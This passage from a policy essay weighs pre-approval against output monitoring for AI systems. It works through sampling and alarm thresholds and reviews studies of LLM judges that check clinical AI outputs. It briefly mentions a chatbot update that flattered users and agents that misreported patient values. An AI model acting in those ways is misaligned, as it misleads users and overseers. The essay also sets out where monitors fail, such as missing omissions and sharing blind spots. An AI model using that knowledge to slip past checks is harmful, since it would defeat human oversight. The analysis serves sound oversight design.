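Economists have studied much the same choice for accidents in general. *Prior Regulation versus Post Liability* (Wittman, 1977) describes it as monitoring either inputs or outputs, and the choice depends largely on what each costs to measure. For example, police can cheaply measure a driver's speed, which is an input, while crashes, the output, are too rare to reveal much about one driver.

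Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, compared safety rules with lawsuits and identified four considerations:

1. Who knows more about the risk. If companies know more than the regulator, liability lets them choose their own precautions.
2. Whether the injurer could pay. A company with $10 million has no more financial reason to avoid a $10 billion disaster than a $10 million one.
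3. Whether anyone would sue. Victims may not know what harmed them, or each may have lost too little to bother.
4. What each system costs to run.

Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) puts the first three into a formula. A company that spends *x* on care has a probability *p*(*x*) of causing an accident that does harm *h*. Society wants the company to minimize *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. But if victims sue with probability *q*, and the company has assets *y*, it will minimize

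*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*)

A company therefore spends too little on care whenever *q* is below 1 or the harm exceeds its assets. A regulator can require more care, but in the model it can't tell which companies are dangerous, so it has to set one standard for all, which is too strict for some and too lax for others.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all companies could do $25 million of harm and half could do $81 million. All of them can pay, and spending *x* million dollars on care reduces the chance of an accident to 1/(1 + *x*). If every company took the ideal amount of care, the average cost of care and accidents would be $13.0 million per company. The alternatives cost more:

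| Chance that victims sue | Liability alone | One standard for all | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64% | $13.4 million | $13.6 million | $13.2 million |
| 25% | $16.5 million | $13.6 million | $13.6 million |

Using both a standard and liability is best when lawsuits are fairly likely. The regulator can require only $4 million of care, instead of about $6.3 million, because the fear of lawsuits leads the dangerous companies to spend $6.2 million anyway. If lawsuits are unlikely, adding liability to the standard has no benefit.

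Checking only after harm can also save a lot of money. *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (Shavell, 2012) gives an example in which sprinklers reduce a restaurant's risk of fire from 4 percent to 1 percent. Inspecting every restaurant costs $500 each. A court investigation also costs $500, but because it happens only after a fire, the average is $5 per restaurant with sprinklers. Randomly sampling an AI system's decisions does not save money this way, because reviewers read just as many decisions when the system works well. But sampling can catch a fault before anyone is hurt, and it does not depend on a victim noticing.

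For AI, one of Shavell's considerations favors judging results, because developers know far more about their models than regulators do. The law professor Kyle Logue makes this argument about companies in general, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Case for Regulating After Harms Occur*. Other considerations favor approval in advance, because no developer could pay for an epidemic and a patient may never learn that software caused her stroke. *In Praise of Ex Ante Regulation* also warns that waiting for harm can be prohibitively expensive when companies with limited liability injure outsiders.

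Economists disagree about whether approval should protect a company from lawsuits. In *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013) argue that the risk of mistaken court rulings discourages useful businesses, so meeting a safety standard should reduce a company's liability and sometimes remove it. Shavell would not let compliance excuse a company from liability, because a court can examine many more details of one accident than a regulator can in advance. His answer is more persuasive for general-purpose models, whose uses no examiner can list. The case for some protection is stronger for a device with one narrow task and a good test.

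### A rule for choosing

The practical question is how much harm a fault will do before someone can notice and stop it. If the public can tolerate that much harm, output checks can carry most of the trust. If it can't, the system should have to pass an approval first. This leads to four answers:

- Approval is enough when the exam closely resembles the work, the system and its setting stay the same, the examiner is independent, and an occasional fault does little damage. A program that converts units with a fixed formula might qualify. Few of the systems that people now want to license would.
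- Output checks must carry the trust when the system changes often, exams predict its performance poorly, and its faults are visible, frequent and reversible. A chatbot's tone is a good example, since users noticed OpenAI's flattering update within days.
- Approval must carry the trust when harm is rare, catastrophic, delayed or irreversible. Publishing the weights of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon belongs here, because nobody can take them back.
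- Many systems need both. A robotaxi's software changes often, which calls for constant checking, but a crash can kill someone before any check detects the fault.

The rule applies to each fault and task separately, so the same system may need both approval and output checks. A general-purpose model, for example, may need approval because of what it can do in a cyberattack and output checks because of what it tells voters.

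The hardest systems to oversee change often, behave in ways no available exam can predict, and can do irreversible harm. Neither approval nor output checks can justify much trust in them. The remaining option is to narrow the system's scope until one of these methods can, for example by keeping a model on the developer's servers, limiting who may use it, or withholding its most dangerous tools. If the risk is still too high, the regulator should refuse permission.

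### Sampling 10,000 decisions a month

A hypothetical example shows what output checks can and can't do. A service makes 10,000 decisions a month, and 1 percent are wrong. Then an update raises the error rate to 3 percent. Reviewers check 300 randomly chosen decisions each month and raise an alarm if they find at least seven errors.

Before the update, reviewers should find an average of three errors in 300 decisions, and afterward nine. The actual number varies by luck. By the Poisson approximation, the probability of finding exactly *k* errors when the average is *m* is

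*e*^(−*m*) × *m*^*k* / *k*!

The probability of seven or more errors is about 3 percent when *m* is 3 and 79 percent when *m* is 9. The reviewers would raise a false alarm about once every two and a half years, and they would probably catch the bad update in its first month. If they set the alarm at six errors, they would catch it 88 percent of the time, but they would raise a false alarm about once a year.

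The update causes 200 extra errors a month. If the developer corrects the fault at the end of the month in which the alarm sounds, the service will make about 250 extra errors on average. If the update is equally likely to arrive at the start of any month, a yearly re-examination would take an average of 6.5 months to find the fault, and the service would make an average of 1,300 extra errors in that time.

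Whether the faster detection is worth its price depends on what an error costs. Suppose that reviewing a decision costs $20, an error costs $100, and investigating a false alarm costs $10,000. The yearly exam covers 1,000 decisions, which is enough to make it almost certain to catch the change. With one bad update a year, the costs are roughly:

| | Monthly sampling | Yearly re-examination |
|---|---|---|
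| Reviewing decisions | $72,000 | $20,000 |
| Investigating false alarms | $4,000 | Almost nothing |
| Extra errors | $25,000 | $130,000 |
| Total | $101,000 | $150,000 |

On these figures, monthly sampling is cheaper if an error costs more than about $53. If bad updates came only every other year, that threshold would be about twice as high.

The example so far assumes perfect reviewers. If they instead catch 85 percent of errors and object to 3 percent of correct decisions, they will flag about 11 of the 300 decisions even before the update, causing false alarms in 94 percent of months. Raising the threshold to 19 flags makes false alarms rare again but lowers the chance of catching the update in its first month from 79 percent to 29 percent. Real reviewers may be even less consistent, since physicians in Utah questioned 9 percent of the renewals the AI recommended.

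Even with perfect reviewers, the scheme can't reliably catch rare faults. A fault that affects one decision in 10,000 occurs about once a month, and the sample has only a 3 percent chance of including it. After a year, there is still about a 70 percent chance that the reviewers have never seen it. Even if they have seen it once, a single error is far below the alarm threshold. By the 3/*n* rule, they would have to check 30,000 decisions without finding the fault to be confident that it is rarer than one in 10,000, which would take more than eight years at 300 a month.

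An exam can detect a rare fault much more reliably than random sampling if the examiner knows what might trigger it. For example, if the fault occurs whenever a patient takes a particular combination of drugs, an examiner can present that combination a hundred times in an afternoon, while reviewers who sample at random have to wait for such a patient. Reviewers can also target known dangers by checking every decision that involves one and sampling the rest. Neither exams nor reviews help much with a rare danger that nobody has thought of, which is another reason to limit what a new system may do.

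### Automated reviewers

A developer could check far more than 300 decisions a month if another AI model reviewed them. In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, an AI judge evaluated a summary of medical records in 22 seconds on average, compared with 600 seconds for a person, and was about as consistent with the experts as they were with one another. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* reports 93 percent agreement between an AI judge and physicians in classifying AI answers to patients' questions about surgery.

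People are not a perfect standard either. In *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, a senior ophthalmologist and a trainee agreed 84 percent of the time on the accuracy of answers to questions about eyes. The AI judge agreed with the senior ophthalmologist slightly more often than the trainee did.

But when errors are uncommon, even a judge that catches all of them can be wrong in most of its warnings. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) describes a judge that caught every answer most clinicians considered unsafe. Those were only 6.7 percent of all the answers, but the judge flagged 44 percent, so about 85 percent of its warnings were false.

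In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) copied correct records of AI agents working in a simulated hospital system and planted one error in each copy, such as a tenfold overdose or a skipped lab test. Six open-weight models then judged the correct and faulty versions separately. When given only the agent's final answer, they flagged more than half of the correct records and could not distinguish them from faulty ones. When also given the agent's actions and the hospital data, one of the two best models caught 85 percent of the errors and flagged 3 percent of the correct records. An automated reviewer evidently needs the underlying records, as a physician reviewing prescription renewals does.

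Those are the same rates as for the imperfect reviewers in the sampling example, but an automated judge can check all 10,000 decisions instead of 300. It will flag about 382 in a normal month and 546 after the bad update, a difference too large to be explained by chance. People can then check the flagged decisions. If the automated check costs 10 cents per decision, the whole process costs about $8,600 in a normal month and finds around 85 of the 100 errors, at roughly $100 each. Random sampling by people costs $6,000 a month and finds three errors, at $2,000 each. Automated review would therefore cost somewhat more per month but about 20 times less per error found.

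This calculation works only for errors that the judge can recognize, and judges often miss some kinds. On average, Ghafouri's judges caught only about half of the cases in which an agent misreported a value from the patient's record. In a few of these cases, a judge noted the discrepancy in its explanation but still called the record safe.

Judges also have trouble noticing omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested eight kinds of judge on correct clinical notes and flawed versions of them. When the flaw was an added or altered fact, the judges scored the flawed note lower in 79 to 94 percent of pairs. When a fact was missing, they did so in only 50 to 63 percent, where chance would give 50 percent. Having the model list the facts from the consultation and look for each one in the note helped, but the more sensitive of two such methods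 still found only 37 percent of the notes with missing facts. Physicians in another study that Fox and colleagues cite caught omissions about as often as other errors, so human reviewers could catch some of the omissions that judges miss.

Results also vary widely between models. Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, tested open models as judges of German medical documents. The judges caught between 13 and 90 percent of harmful errors in letters to patients, depending on the model and its instructions. The judge that caught the most harmful errors agreed least with the experts overall. Pakull and colleagues concluded that these judges are not a safe substitute for experts. The strongest models of late 2026 would probably do better, but a regulator would still have to test them on the specific task.

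Adding more judges of the same kind doesn't help much. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that a second reader improves safety only if it doesn't fail on the same cases as the first. Combining all six of Ghafouri's judges was barely better than using the best one alone, because they tended to miss the same errors. A majority vote of the judges, combined with a simple program that checked fixed rules, caught 97 percent of errors. A developer that uses one model to review another version of the same model should therefore expect the two to share some mistakes.

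An overseer can correct for a judge's known mistakes when estimating the overall error rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a standard formula for this. Written in terms of errors, it is

true error rate = (*m* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

Here *m* is the share of decisions the judge flags, *s* is the share of errors it catches, and *f* is the share of correct decisions it wrongly flags. If the judge flags 5.46 percent of decisions, with *s* = 0.85 and *f* = 0.03, the true error rate is 3 percent.

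The correction assumes that *s* and *f* stay the same. Suppose an update changes only the system's writing style, and the judge starts flagging 5 percent of correct decisions. It would then flag 5.8 percent of all decisions, and the formula would give an error rate of 3.4 percent when the real rate was still 1 percent. People therefore have to check a fresh sample after each significant update. They should include some decisions the judge did not flag, since those contain the errors it misses. On one benchmark of human preferences, none of the seven judges tested gave a more precise estimate than the same number of human labels used directly. An AI judge did on an easier benchmark.

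### What should happen after an alarm

An alarm is useful only if someone has to act on it. In the sampling example, reviewers could sensibly start by checking another 500 decisions within a few days. They should find about five errors if the error rate is 1 percent and about 15 if it is 3 percent. If they treat ten or more errors as confirmation, they will confirm 93 percent of real changes and only 3 percent of false alarms. In the meantime, the developer could restore the previous version if it still works and has no dangerous flaw.

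If the errors occur mostly in one task or setting, the regulator can bar the system from it and let the rest of the service continue. California did this when it barred Waymo from freeways but not from city streets.

When the errors are spread across the service, people may have to review every decision before it takes effect. Utah's newer prescription pilots return to this kind of review after a severe injury. At $20 per decision, full review would cost $200,000 a month in the example, so most services can only use it temporarily. It also doesn't help if the reviewers can't recognize the fault or don't have time to look for it.

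The regulator should be able to suspend a system before it makes seven errors. One death that the system probably caused, or good evidence that the company hid a fault, can be enough to stop the service while the regulator investigates. If people depend on the service, such as a rural clinic's only source of prescriptions, the regulator also needs a plan for who will do the work in the meantime.

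The system should pass a new exam before it regains its full scope, because the correction could cause new faults. The exam should include the cases that went wrong, similar cases that the developer hasn't seen, and a broad sample of the old cases. Reviewers could then check perhaps 1,000 decisions a month until the new version has built up a record. If a company can't safely gather evidence in normal use, the regulator should allow supervised tests.

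The regulator should set the error thresholds and the responses to crossing them before the service starts, when nobody knows whom they will hurt. But automatic penalties give a company's own reviewers a reason to overlook the error that would cross a threshold. The remedy that worked in Gujarat was to have someone other than the company assign and pay the reviewers and recheck some of their work.
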